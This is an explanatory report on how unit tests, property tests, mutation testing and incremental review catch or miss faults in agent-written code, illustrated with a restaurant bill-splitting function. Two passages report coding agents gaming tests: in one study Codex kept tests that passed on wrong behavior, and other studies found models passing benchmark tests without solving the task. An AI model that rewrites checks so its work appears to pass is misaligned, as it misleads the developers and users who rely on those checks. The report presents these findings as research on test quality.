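Some faults take more effort to find by reading the code than by running it. One of the bugs that Tufano and colleagues planted was in a program that converts decimal numbers to other systems, including hexadecimal (base 16). The program used 8 where it should have used 16. A reader has to notice that one wrong number among a hundred lines that look fine, but anyone who ran the program to convert 255 to hexadecimal would get 377 instead of FF.

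## What do unit tests show, and what do they miss?

A passing unit test shows that the code works for one chosen input, if the expected answer is right. It doesn't show that the code works for other inputs. The test's value depends on how well a person or model chose the input and the expected answer, and an agent that writes the code often chooses both.

### The missing cent

Suppose a restaurant app has to split a bill among several customers. The app stores money in whole cents, and an agent submits this function.

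```python
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    share = total_cents // people
    return [share] * people
```

In Python, `//` divides and throws away any remainder. The last line returns a list with one share for each person. The agent also submits a test, which fails if the statement after `assert` is false.

```python
def test_four_people():
    assert split_bill(100, 4) == [25, 25, 25, 25]
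```

If a function splits a restaurant bill evenly, a test with four people sharing 100 cents passes because each owes 25. A second test with three people reveals a fault: the function charges them 33 cents each, which comes to 99, so the restaurant loses a cent.

```python
def test_three_people():
    assert split_bill(100, 3) == [34, 33, 33]
```

This test fails because the function returns `[33, 33, 33]`. To write it, somebody had to think of a bill that doesn't divide evenly. They also had to decide that the first customer pays the extra cent, which the original request may not have mentioned.

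A programmer can state that the shares must add up to the total, instead of working out individual answers. A property test checks this general property on many computer-generated inputs.

```python
def test_shares_add_up():
    for _ in range(300):
        total = random.randint(0, 100_000)
        people = random.randint(1, 20)
        assert sum(split_bill(total, people)) == total
```

This test checks 300 random bills of up to $1,000, each for up to 20 people. The faulty function loses money on about 82 percent of such bills, so the test will almost certainly fail within the first few. It would also catch a function that rounds every share up, or one that leaves out the last customer. Nobody has to foresee these mistakes, because each makes the shares add up to the wrong amount.

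Wrong code can satisfy a property. A function that charges the first customer for everything passes this test, so the programmer should add a second property, that no two shares differ by more than a cent. Experts overlook gaps like this too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labeled the specification "strong", but a function that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

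This version of the function has both properties.

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    share, left_over = divmod(total_cents, people)
    return [share + 1] * left_over + [share] * (people - left_over)
```

Here `divmod` returns the basic share and the number of cents left over, and the function charges that many customers one cent more.

### What 300 passes in a row establish

The corrected function passes all 300 random trials. If it still failed on a fraction p of such bills, it would pass n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1 percent failure rate, it would pass all 300 only about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049).

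Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives the limit for any number of trials. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If there are no failures in n random trials, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. So 300 trials without a failure put the rate below about 1 percent, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1 percent. A restaurant chain that splits 100,000 bills a day would want far more than 300 trials, since a 1 percent failure rate would mean 1,000 wrong bills a day. More trials of a function this simple take almost no time to run.

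The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that their inputs are drawn at random from the same mix as real use. Hand-picked unit tests don't meet this assumption. People tend to pick inputs whose answers are easy to work out, and 300 tests on bills that divide evenly would all pass on the original, faulty function. Programmers and agents also revise the code until the tests pass, so a final run with no failures can't be treated as a random sample.

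Hand-picked tests are better at finding rare faults that somebody can anticipate. Suppose the function failed only when the total was zero, as it might be after a voucher. The 300 random bills would have about a 0.3 percent chance of including that case, but a programmer who thought of it would need only one test. Random trials also can't find faults on inputs that the generator never produces. For example, the property test never tries zero people, which would crash both versions of the function.

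### Coverage and planted faults

A common measure of a set of tests is line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run. Low coverage is a useful warning, because a test can't catch a fault in a line it never runs. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the tests will catch faults. The four-person test, for example, runs every line of the faulty function and still misses the lost cent.

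Mutation testing measures how well tests detect mistakes. A tool makes many copies of the program and plants one small fault in each, for example by swapping a plus for a minus or changing a number by one. It then runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that make at least one test fail. The table shows what three such faults would do to the corrected function.

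| Planted fault | 100 cents, 4 people | 100 cents, 3 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 34, 33, 33 |
| `share + 1` becomes `share - 1` | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 32, 33, 33 |
| `share + 1` becomes `share + 0` | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 33, 33, 33 |
| `people - left_over` becomes `people + left_over` | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 34, 33, 33, 33, 33 |

The three-person test catches all three of these faults. The four-person test catches none of them because its bill has no cents left over, so its mutation score is zero even though its line coverage is 100 percent.

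A high mutation score can mislead too. The tool can only alter code that exists, so if the restaurant lets small children eat free and the function ignores that rule, there is no line to alter. The tool also uses the current code as the standard for correct behavior, even if that code has a bug. Suppose somebody tests the original function by checking that splitting 100 cents among three people gives `[33, 33, 33]`. That test passes and catches many planted faults, so it raises the score, but it would fail if somebody fixed the function to include the missing cent.

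Mutation testing is also slow, because the tests have to run again for every planted fault. Bekmyradov (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Generated Unit Tests*, estimated that fully analyzing SAP HANA, a large commercial database system, would take several years of continuous computing, so the study examined only one component.

### How strong are the tests that LLMs write?

*How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, January 2026) compared ways of getting LLMs to write tests for six open-source Java projects, which contained 3,657 methods (functions that belong to a class). Plainly asking the model to test each method, then sending back error messages for a few rounds, worked better than four specialized tools. But with GPT-4o-mini, the tests produced this way reached only 50 percent line coverage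 and a mutation score of 34 percent. Only about half of the model's tests compiled and passed, and the researchers discarded the rest.

Those models date from 2024. Bekmyradov tested four models from 2025 on the SAP HANA component, whose code is private, and on LevelDB, a smaller open-source database. When the models wrote complete test suites for LevelDB from its source code, all four had mutation scores of 100 percent, compared with 53 percent for the project's own tests. On SAP HANA, the best line coverage was 62 percent and the best mutation score was 25 percent. SAP's own tests scored substantially higher on both measures, but the exact figures are confidential.

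The perfect LevelDB scores are less impressive than they look. The tests ran only 63 to 83 percent of the project's lines, so the scores must leave out faults in the rest. The models had also probably seen LevelDB and its tests in training. But the SAP HANA component was more than three times as large, so memorization may not explain the whole difference in scores.

Some of the SAP HANA tests checked almost nothing. Most of the models' first attempts didn't compile, so Bekmyradov sent the error messages back for up to ten rounds of repairs. The weaker models often got their code to compile by writing empty or trivial tests. One test created a list of three numbers and checked that the list contained them.

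Newer agents do much better. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had three agents write new ones. They renamed parts of the code to make it harder for the agents to rely on memory. They also replaced each function with a version that did nothing and counted the tests that still passed, which they call vacuous.

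| Who wrote the tests | Line coverage | Mutation score | Vacuous tests | Lines covered per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 92.6% | 81.8% | 13.5% | 2.2 |
| Cursor with Grok 4.6 | 91.3% | 77.6% | 12.3% | 3.7 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 72.4% | 8.1% | 11.6 |
| The projects' own programmers | 76.2% | 62.5% | 10.7% | 8.5 |

The agents' lead over human-written tests was smaller on larger projects. On projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex's tests were about as good as the human ones, and only Claude Code's were far better. Many commercial programs are much larger, and Pasternak and colleagues point out that large companies often have better tests than these projects did. Claude Code got much of its lead by writing far more tests, which somebody then has to maintain.

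These scores measure how well the tests protect working code from future mistakes, not how many existing bugs they would find, because the researchers kept only tests that passed on the existing code. If the project had contained the faulty function, they would have thrown out an agent's correct test for `[34, 33, 33]`.

Coding agents sometimes avoid test failures by changing the expected answer. In 11 percent of 675 runs, Codex kept tests that passed on wrong behavior or no longer checked what they were meant to. In some of these runs, it had already identified the behavior as wrong. In 56 percent of runs, there was no sign that Codex had measured coverage, so it had passing results but no record of what the tests missed. Adding warnings about these problems to Codex's instructions improved most measures.

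Agents' tests can also give less consistent results than people's. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) analyzed more than 200,000 files and found that agents' tests checked results about as strictly as people's and covered common edge cases, such as zero, much more often. But the agents' tests were more likely to give different results from run to run, for example because they used random numbers without fixing the starting point. Programmers call such tests flaky and tend to ignore them, as they do other tools that raise too many false alarms.

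### When the code and the tests share a mistake

A unit test can pass because it contains the same misunderstanding as the code, a problem that *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) sums up as "consistency is not correctness." Suppose an agent takes "divide the bill equally" to mean that everyone must pay exactly the same amount. It writes a faulty function, then a test that expects three people sharing 100 cents to pay 33 each. That input exposes the fault by leaving one cent unpaid, but the test passes because its expected answer is also wrong.

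Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how having already written the code affects the tests a model writes. They collected faulty solutions to short Python tasks from five models, then asked the models for tests both in the same conversation as the faulty code and in a new conversation that included only the task description. A test counted as catching the fault if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

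Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14 percent of the faults, while tests written from the description alone caught about 25 percent. Line coverage was between 95 and 99 percent in both cases, so a team looking only at coverage would have missed the difference.

Tests written from both the description and the code caught only about 2 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the code once they could see it. Asking the models to reason step by step or check their own tests didn't solve the problem either. With one of these methods, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote almost twice as many tests, but they caught fewer faults than those it wrote from the description. Tests based on the descriptions did better than tests based on the code even when the researchers made the descriptions vaguer.

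Konstantinou and colleagues left out faults that were easy to detect and tested mostly small or old models, so the 25 percent figure isn't a general success rate. The comparison between the two methods is more useful. All five models did better when they hadn't seen the code.

A team can therefore improve an agent's tests by asking for them in a new conversation that contains the request but not the code. This won't remove every shared mistake. *Who Verifies the Builder?* points out that two copies of a model have the same training and may misread a request in the same way. Mehta found that Claude misread one Astropy bug report identically on five separate attempts. Having a different model write the tests may help more. The most dependable system in Hamdi's engineering experiment used a different model, but it also hid the code from the tester, so the experiment didn't separate the benefits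 of the two.

A second model won't have the restaurant's unwritten rules either, so someone who knows them has to decide who pays the extra cent and whether small children count. That person needs to supply or approve the expected answers but doesn't need to write the test code.

### Writing and approving tests first

A person can approve expected answers before seeing any code. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a research system that generates several programs from one request and looks for inputs that give different results. The user sees a test based on one of these inputs and decides whether its expected result is right. For the restaurant, the test might expect three people who share 100 cents to pay 34, 33 and 33. If the user approves, TiCoder discards the programs that give a different answer and keeps the test for later.

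In an experiment, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 percent of the time with TiCoder and 40 percent without it. They also found the work less mentally demanding with TiCoder, and the original report, *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), found that they took no longer. The experiment was small and used short benchmark problems and models that are now old. But the benefit should still apply to newer models, because TiCoder's questions reveal what the user wants, which even a better model needs as input.

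Writing tests before code, known as test-driven development, can also help a model when no person approves the tests. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write tests before solving short programming problems. The models solved 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points more problems than with the best alternative prompt, a small gain.

The gains were larger when an agent filled in missing functions in existing projects and could run its tests and revise both the tests and the code. With GPT-5-mini, its success rate was 78 percent, compared with 61 percent for a simple standard agent. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the rates were 91 and 84 percent. The two agents also had different tools, so writing the tests first may account for only part of the difference.

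Test-driven development works only if the model can interpret a failed test. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) tried several forms of it on 20 web applications. In one setup, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points, from 68 percent. But Qwen3.5 didn't consistently benefit, because it misread test results, made unnecessary repairs and used up its attempts before reaching the real faults.

Models sometimes pass tests without solving the task. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this in 73 percent of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it compared for Claude Fable 5, but in only 11 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. The confirmed share fell from 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Property tests make some shortcuts harder. A function could pass the three-person test by returning `[34, 33, 33]` whenever three people split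 a 100-cent bill, but that shortcut wouldn't pass a property test with 300 random bills.

### Tests made for a single change

Most unit tests pass when first written and stay in the project to catch later mistakes. Meta also generates tests that are meant to fail. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system. Before a proposed change joins the shared code, the system looks for tests that pass on the old code but fail on the change.

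The system first has an LLM infer the change's purpose from its code, title and summary. The LLM then lists ways an attempt at this change could go wrong. For each one, the system plants a matching fault in the old code and writes a test that catches it. It then runs these tests on the real change. If one fails, the change has altered the program's behavior in a way that might be a mistake.

Suppose a colleague tries to simplify the corrected bill function by going back to plain integer division. A generated test might fail because the shares for three people, which used to add up to 100 cents, now add up to 99. But most changes are supposed to alter the program's behavior, so most of these failures are false alarms. Meta filters the failures with fixed rules and several LLMs, which cut the number that people had to review by about 70 percent.

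Over about six weeks in 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers about suspicious results. Eight of the results were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. The other 33 were false alarms, which took a few minutes at most to dismiss because engineers only had to answer a question, such as whether a value that used to be true should now be false, instead of reading a test.

The method also produced a suspicious failure for 7.9 percent of the changes it examined, compared with 1.6 percent for ordinary tests that Meta generated from planted faults without looking at the change. Becker and colleagues don't know how many bugs the system missed, and Meta ran it only on changes it considered risky. The method also depends on the old code being right. If the bill function had lost a cent from the start, there would have been no earlier correct behavior to compare it with.

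### Faults outside the tested piece

A unit test usually runs one piece of code on its own, so programmers often replace the parts around it with simple stand-ins called mocks. A test for the online shop's discount code might use a mock database that always returns a price of 50 dollars. The test is fast and works even if the real database is down. But if a colleague switches the real database from dollars to cents, the mock will keep returning dollars and the test will keep passing. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely to add mocks, and warns that this may make their tests worse at checking how parts of a program work together. It suggests giving agents written guidance on when to use mocks, but somebody also needs to test the real parts together.

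Functional tests can also miss security holes. Every test of `split_bill` could pass while the app let any customer open another table's bill. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) tested current models on SusVibes, the benchmark of feature requests in existing projects, and found that leading agents wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten tasks. A programmer can write a test that tries to open another table's bill and checks that the app refuses, but only if someone has thought of that attack.

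## Does working in small chunks reduce unnoticed errors?

Reading and testing code both miss some faults, but they may miss fewer when the change is small. Many programmers therefore ask an agent for one small change at a time and check it before requesting the next. The practice is older than LLMs, but agents make it harder to stick to, because asking for a 2,000-line change takes no more effort than asking for a 20-line one.

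### How small chunks could help

Suppose the online shop decides to store its prices in cents instead of dollars. An agent could change everything at once, or it could work in four chunks: the stored prices, then the checkout, then refunds, then invoices.

Smaller chunks give the reviewer less to remember. In a large change, a reviewer who sees a line dividing a price by 100 has to remember whether another file has already done so. If the chunk only deals with refunds, the reviewer has far fewer places to check.

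Small chunks also let somebody find a mistake before later work builds on it. If the agent turns $19.99 into 1,900 cents and nobody notices, it may build the checkout, refunds and invoices on the wrong prices and write tests that check for the wrong totals. Correcting the price then makes those tests fail, and somebody has to work out which tests were wrong.

Small chunks also make the cause of a problem easier to find. If invoices were right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, and only one small chunk went live in between, the team knows where to look first. With 50 chunks, a programmer can test the version in the middle, see which half the problem began in, and repeat, finding the chunk in at most six tests. If all the work went live as one large change, the same search can't show which part of it caused the problem.

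Finally, the team can undo one chunk and keep the rest, although this gets harder once other chunks depend on it or it has changed stored data. For example, if the shop restored its old code after converting its stored prices from dollars to cents, that code would read 1,999 cents as 1,999 dollars.

Finding a problem's cause and undoing a change help only after somebody has noticed the problem. Small chunks reduce unnoticed errors only if they help reviewers spot faults or stop one fault from leading to others.

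### The arithmetic of fifty steps

Suppose a project takes 50 steps and an agent gets each one right 98 percent of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. Then suppose a reviewer checks every step and catches 80 percent of the errors, and the agent fixes those correctly. The chance that a step still has an error is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, so the chance that no error remains is 0.996⁵⁰, or about 82 percent.

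All of that improvement comes from the checking. A reviewer who read all 50 steps together at the end and still caught 80 percent of the errors would leave the same 82 percent chance that none remained. In this calculation, small steps help only if they raise the share of errors the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches only half the errors in one huge diff, the chance that none remain falls to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent.

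The calculation also assumes that errors in different steps are independent, which is rarely true. An agent that wasn't given the shop's gift-card rule will fail to apply it in every step where it's needed. In the most extreme case, the agent gets every step wrong in 2 percent of projects and every step right in the rest. It still gets 98 percent of steps right, but it finishes 98 percent of projects without an error instead of 36 percent.

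Reviewers' mistakes can be related in the same way. If a second reviewer also caught 80 percent of errors, independently of the first, the chance that no errors remained would rise from 82 to 96 percent. If both reviewers missed the same errors because neither knew the gift-card rule, the chance would stay at 82 percent.

Errors can also lead to more errors. If the project is checked only at the end, the agent will have built an average of 24.5 further steps on each mistake. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark called EvoClaw, in which agents built on their own earlier code across 98 milestones and pass rates fell from 80 to 38 percent.

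Two steps that are each correct can also clash, for example when one uses dollars and the other uses cents. Fifty steps form 1,225 pairs. If each pair had a 1 in 10,000 chance of clashing, and nobody checked for clashes, the 82 percent chance of an error-free project would drop to 72 percent.

### Do reviewers catch more in smaller changes?

The October 2026 benchmark *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* gave AI reviewers 1,000 review tasks from open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. The reviewers were less likely to catch the bug in a larger diff. The estimated odds ratio was 0.591 for an increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of the number of changed lines. With that increase, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of bugs would catch about 47 percent.

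Diffs that mixed several kinds of change, such as source code, tests and settings, also had lower odds (odds ratio 0.795). The researchers suggest splitting unrelated changes into separate pull requests.

This is a correlation. The researchers adjusted for the type and severity of the bug, the programming language and several other factors, but large changes may contain subtler bugs for reasons they didn't measure. A large change may also contain several bugs, and an AI reviewer that reported the others instead of the known one would get no credit. To show that size is the cause, researchers would have to give some reviewers a whole change and others the same change split into pieces. The benchmark's researchers didn't do this, and they tested AI reviewers rather than people, though they cite earlier research in which people made fewer useful comments on larger changes.

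Agents tend to combine tasks. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made using Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same developers made without it. In a sample of the merged pull requests, 39.9 percent of those made with the agent had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2 percent of the others. The pull requests made with the agent also typically added twice as many lines, 48 rather than 24.

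Combining tasks isn't always bad. The most common combination was a new feature with its tests, followed by reorganized code with tests and a bug fix with tests. Splitting those would separate the code from the evidence that it works.

The study also lists excessive size among the main reasons why projects rejected agents' pull requests. One maintainer wrote, "Closing in favor of smaller, more focused PRs to make reviews more manageable." But maintainers gave this reason for only 3 of the 92 rejections, and gave no reason for 59. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites two larger studies in which projects merged agents' bigger pull requests less often. This could mean that bigger changes have more faults, or that maintainers don't want to read them. Either way, a rejected change can't put an unnoticed error into production, so rejection rates are weak evidence about the errors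 people miss in the changes they merge.

### Small batches in company data

Google's DORA research program studies how organizations build and release software, mostly through surveys. Its latest annual report, *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), draws on answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Harvey and DeBellis, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*, 2025). The report lists "working in small batches" as a capability for teams that use AI. cusy's *DORA Report 2025* describes this as breaking changes into manageable units that a team can test and evaluate quickly.

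Pariseau, a journalist at TechTarget, reports that DORA recommends small batches to teams that want to improve their product's performance while using AI. DORA's survey can't show that small batches cause the improvement, because a well-run team may use small batches and also have better tests, more experienced reviewers and a clearer idea of what its customers want.

Product performance is also a poor measure of unnoticed errors. DORA's stability measure is more relevant, because it covers how often a release causes problems that the team has to fix. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, writes that AI improved throughput but often reduced stability. In the previous year's survey, every 25 percent increase in AI adoption went with an estimated 7.2 percent drop in stability, according to DXCoach's *AI Impact Brief*. The brief quotes Laura Tacho, a specialist in developer productivity, who thinks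 the risk comes from larger batches rather than bad code. That is a reasonable guess, but the survey didn't test it. The stability measure also covers only failures that people noticed, so a wrong tax rate that nobody has found would not affect it.

Data from Faros' *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* doesn't fit a simple link between batch size and bugs. Faros, which sells software that tracks engineering work, published figures on AI's effect in 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 figures, pull requests were 154 percent larger and bugs per developer were up 9 percent. In the 2026 figures, pull requests were only 51 percent larger, but bugs per developer were up 54 percent. Faros may have studied different companies each year, and developers were merging more pull requests in both, so the figures don't rule out an effect of size. But they suggest that other causes matter at least as much.

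### What repeated editing does to code

A series of small edits can make code worse if nobody reviews them. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten pieces of C and Java code in which experts and scanning tools had found no vulnerabilities. They asked GPT-4o to change each piece ten times in a row, each time starting from its previous answer. They did this separately with four kinds of request: to make the code faster, add features, make it more secure, or simply "improve" it. Nobody corrected the code between rounds.

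The code averaged 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first round, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in the last three rounds. Critical vulnerabilities increased by 37.6 percent after five rounds. In one series, GPT-4o simplified some database code in the second round and removed the protection that stops a user's input from running as a command. Requests for features led to 158 vulnerabilities in total, while requests for better security led to 38.

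The edits probably caused the vulnerabilities, because the code had passed a security review at the start and only the model changed it. But Shukla and colleagues didn't test asking for all the changes at once, so they can't say whether ten small edits are riskier than one large one. GPT-4o is also much weaker than current agents, and programmers seldom ask a model to "improve" the same code ten times.

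Orlanski and colleagues studied newer agents on more realistic work. They wrote 36 programming problems, divided into 196 stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and has to extend its earlier code, without seeing the tests or any future requirements. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text. The tool then has to handle JavaScript and C++, search by the structure of the code, correct what it finds, and support three more languages. An agent that designs the first version only for Python has to redo much of it later.

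GPT-5.5 did best of the 15 models in the paper. It passed every test of the new requirements at 55 of the 196 checkpoints, but at 26 of those 55 it failed at least one test from an earlier checkpoint. A reviewer who checked only whether the latest chunk worked would have approved all 55, including the 26 with a fault in an older feature.

The researchers also measured how the code's structure changed, with a metric they call erosion. They weight each function by its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Cyclomatic complexity counts the separate paths through a function, and is roughly one more than the number of decision points. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10.

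Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 12, so its weight is 12 × √100 = 120. It also has eight simple functions, each with 25 lines and a complexity of 3, so each has a weight of 3 × √25 = 15, and their combined weight is 120. The one complicated function accounts for half of the total weight, so erosion is 50 percent.

Erosion increased during 77 percent of the agents' attempts at a problem. In one case, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The agent wrote almost the same code for each of the program's seven optional settings instead of putting it in one shared function. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or long-winded, increased in 75.5 percent of attempts.

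Human-written code also degrades, but less often. Erosion increased over time in 53 percent of 473 open-source Python projects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because each checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a recorded change to a human project may affect only a few lines. The human projects also had maintainers who could tidy the code or reject a change.

The problem persists in newer models. The table combines their results on the same problems, from Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, with the human averages from the original paper.

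| Code written by | Checkpoints where all new and earlier tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 49% | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 47% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra-high effort | 12.8% | 50% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra-high effort | 16.3% | 56% | 16% |
| Human open-source projects | not tested | 34% | 19% |

GPT-6 Astra wrote about half as much redundant code as GPT-5.5, but a larger share of its code's complexity was in complicated functions, and it passed only three more checkpoints. At medium effort, both GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 had erosion of 70 percent. These figures are averages over all checkpoints, so newer models' code could decay more slowly.

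Erosion can make errors harder to notice, because people accept wrong revisions more often when the code is complex. As programs grew in SlopCodeBench, the share of checkpoints where agents passed the most basic tests fell from 64.6 percent at the start of a problem to 35.5 percent at the end, and the cost per checkpoint more than doubled. The decline may be partly because the later requirements were harder.

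### Faults that no single chunk contains

Splitting a change into chunks can hide a fault from the reviewer. Suppose a shop's checkout code sends dollars to a refund function that expects cents. A reviewer who sees both in one large diff might notice the mismatch, but if they are in separate chunks, each can look right.

In the benchmark of AI reviewers, the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff. Only 46.1 percent of the bugs in the open-source tasks were visible there, and only 22.8 percent in 800 more tasks from two large company codebases. Finding the rest required knowing the project, looking at other files or testing the running program. Making the diffs smaller wouldn't have removed the need for any of this.

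Human reviewers sometimes remember relevant code outside the change they are reviewing. Farrag analyzed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5 percent named existing code outside the change. In one, an agent had edited documentation, and the reviewer pointed out that people more commonly used a different function, from a file the agent hadn't touched. Such comments were more common in larger codebases, with the odds rising by 35 percent for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. An increase of that size would take 6.5 percent to about 8.6 percent. Human-written pull requests showed a similar pattern. The true shares are probably higher, because Farrag's software missed many references.

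A reviewer can only point to code they know about, and unmerged changes are easy to overlook. Confident Commit (2026), in *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, reports on data from CircleCI, a company that sells automated testing. By August 2026, oversized changes and broken builds had become less of a problem, but on a typical day automated checks were running on 40 percent more unfinished lines of work than early in the year. If ten agents each work on a small chunk, all ten chunks can pass their own tests and still clash when the team merges them.

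### Fifty approvals instead of one

Someone who splits a project into 50 chunks has to decide 50 times whether to approve a chunk, and will almost always approve it. If each chunk independently has a 2 percent chance of containing an error, about 64 percent of 50-chunk projects will contain at least one.

People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are that rare. If code reviewers had the same miss rates as the participants in Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment, working in small chunks would make unnoticed errors more likely. Missing 10 percent of errors in a single large review would leave a 90 percent chance that no errors remained, while missing 31 percent in 50 small reviews would leave a 73 percent chance.

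That comparison leaves out the extra difficulty of reading a large diff, and it assumes quick, final answers. The danger is smaller for a reviewer who spends a minute on each chunk than for one who approves chunks as fast as an agent produces them.

### Do better agents justify bigger chunks?

The best chunk size depends partly on how much time the team spends checking and redoing work. Each check takes some time, however small the chunk, because the reviewer has to stop other work and remember what the project is doing. But the longer the team waits to check, the more work it may have to redo.

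Suppose each check finds every error and takes 10 minutes in addition to the reading, and each step that the agent built on a mistake takes 15 minutes to redo. In a chunk of n steps, a mistake has an average of (n − 1)/2 later steps built on it by the time of the check. The table shows the total minutes spent on checks and repeated work in a 50-step project.

| Steps per chunk | Agent wrong on 2% of steps | Agent wrong on 0.5% of steps |
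|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 130 | 108 |
| 10 | 118 | 67 |
| 25 | 200 | 65 |
| 50 | 378 | 102 |

The best chunk size is approximately √(2c / pr), where c is the fixed time per check, p is the chance of an error in a step, and r is the time to redo a step. This gives about 8 steps for the first agent and 16 for the second. An agent that makes a quarter as many errors therefore justifies chunks only twice as large. Checking every step is the slowest option for both agents.

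This reasoning does justify larger chunks for better agents, but it leaves out the errors that the reviewer misses. A better agent doesn't help a person read a larger diff. If the agent also redoes work faster and more cheaply, the mistakes that somebody catches matter less, and the case for small chunks depends more on the mistakes that nobody catches.

The right chunk size also depends on the work. Renaming a function across 200 files is a large but nearly uniform change, and a compiler will catch most mistakes in it. A three-line change to how the shop calculates refunds may deserve a separate review. A team that applies the same line limit to every change would treat the rename as the greater risk.

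### What a small chunk needs

A chunk is easiest to check when it does one complete thing that somebody can run. For example, a chunk might convert refunds to cents and include tests that compare the amount refunded with the amount paid. The first 200 lines of a 2,000-line conversion are harder to check because the program may not work until the other 1,800 are added. The tests belong in the same chunk as the code, even though they make the diff longer.

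GPT-5.5 had 26 checkpoints where the new features worked but older ones had faults, so every chunk has to pass the earlier tests as well as the new ones. Some tests also have to run the real parts together. For the shop, one test could be to buy an item for $19.99, refund it, and check that the customer's balance and the invoice agree. This would catch a mix-up between dollars and cents no matter how many chunks it was spread across.

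Someone also has to review the whole program periodically and ask the agent to simplify it, because the code can decay without any single chunk looking bad enough to reject. Instructions to the agent can do only part of this work. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, its average erosion fell from 49 to 21 percent, but the share of checkpoints where it passed every test also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. Across the models they tried, such instructions made the initial code cleaner but did little to slow its decay. Asking for a written plan first didn't slow it much either.

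It is less clear how often a person should review the code. Shukla and colleagues recommend no more than three rounds of AI edits between human reviews. But their code already had about two vulnerabilities per sample after one round, and they found no significant difference between one round and the next. They also didn't test the effect of human review. A function that protects customers' payments may need review after every edit.

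## What happens when companies ship large amounts of AI-written code?

When companies adopt coding agents, their programmers write much more code, but the amount of work they finish rises far less. Much of the extra code waits in review. Company records measure missed bugs less precisely than experiments with deliberately planted bugs do, but they cover hundreds of thousands of programmers doing their ordinary jobs.

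### More code, little more finished work

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), by two Harvard economists, is the largest study so far. It uses data from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms, about 700,000 workers and 300 million recorded events, such as pull requests, meetings and completed tasks, from January 2021 to March 2026. Research grants paid for the study, and Jellyfish checked the manuscript only for confidential information.

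Output changes for many reasons besides agents, so comparing each firm before and after it adopted them would mislead. Suppose one company gets agents in March, and by May its programmers have gone from 100 pull requests a week to 140. A second company, which won't get agents until the autumn, goes from 100 to 110 over the same months. The second company's growth suggests that the first would have gained 10 anyway, so the estimated effect of the agents is (140 − 100) − (110 − 100) = 30 pull requests a week. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Chen and Stratton use a "staggered" version, in which firms adopted agents at different times, so a busy season is less likely to be mistaken for an effect of AI.

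The method assumes that without agents both companies would have grown at the same pace. Chen and Stratton consider this plausible because legal and security approval takes longer at some firms than at others, for reasons mostly unrelated to growth. But if a firm changes something else in the same month, such as its rules on who must approve code, the method counts the result as an effect of the agents.

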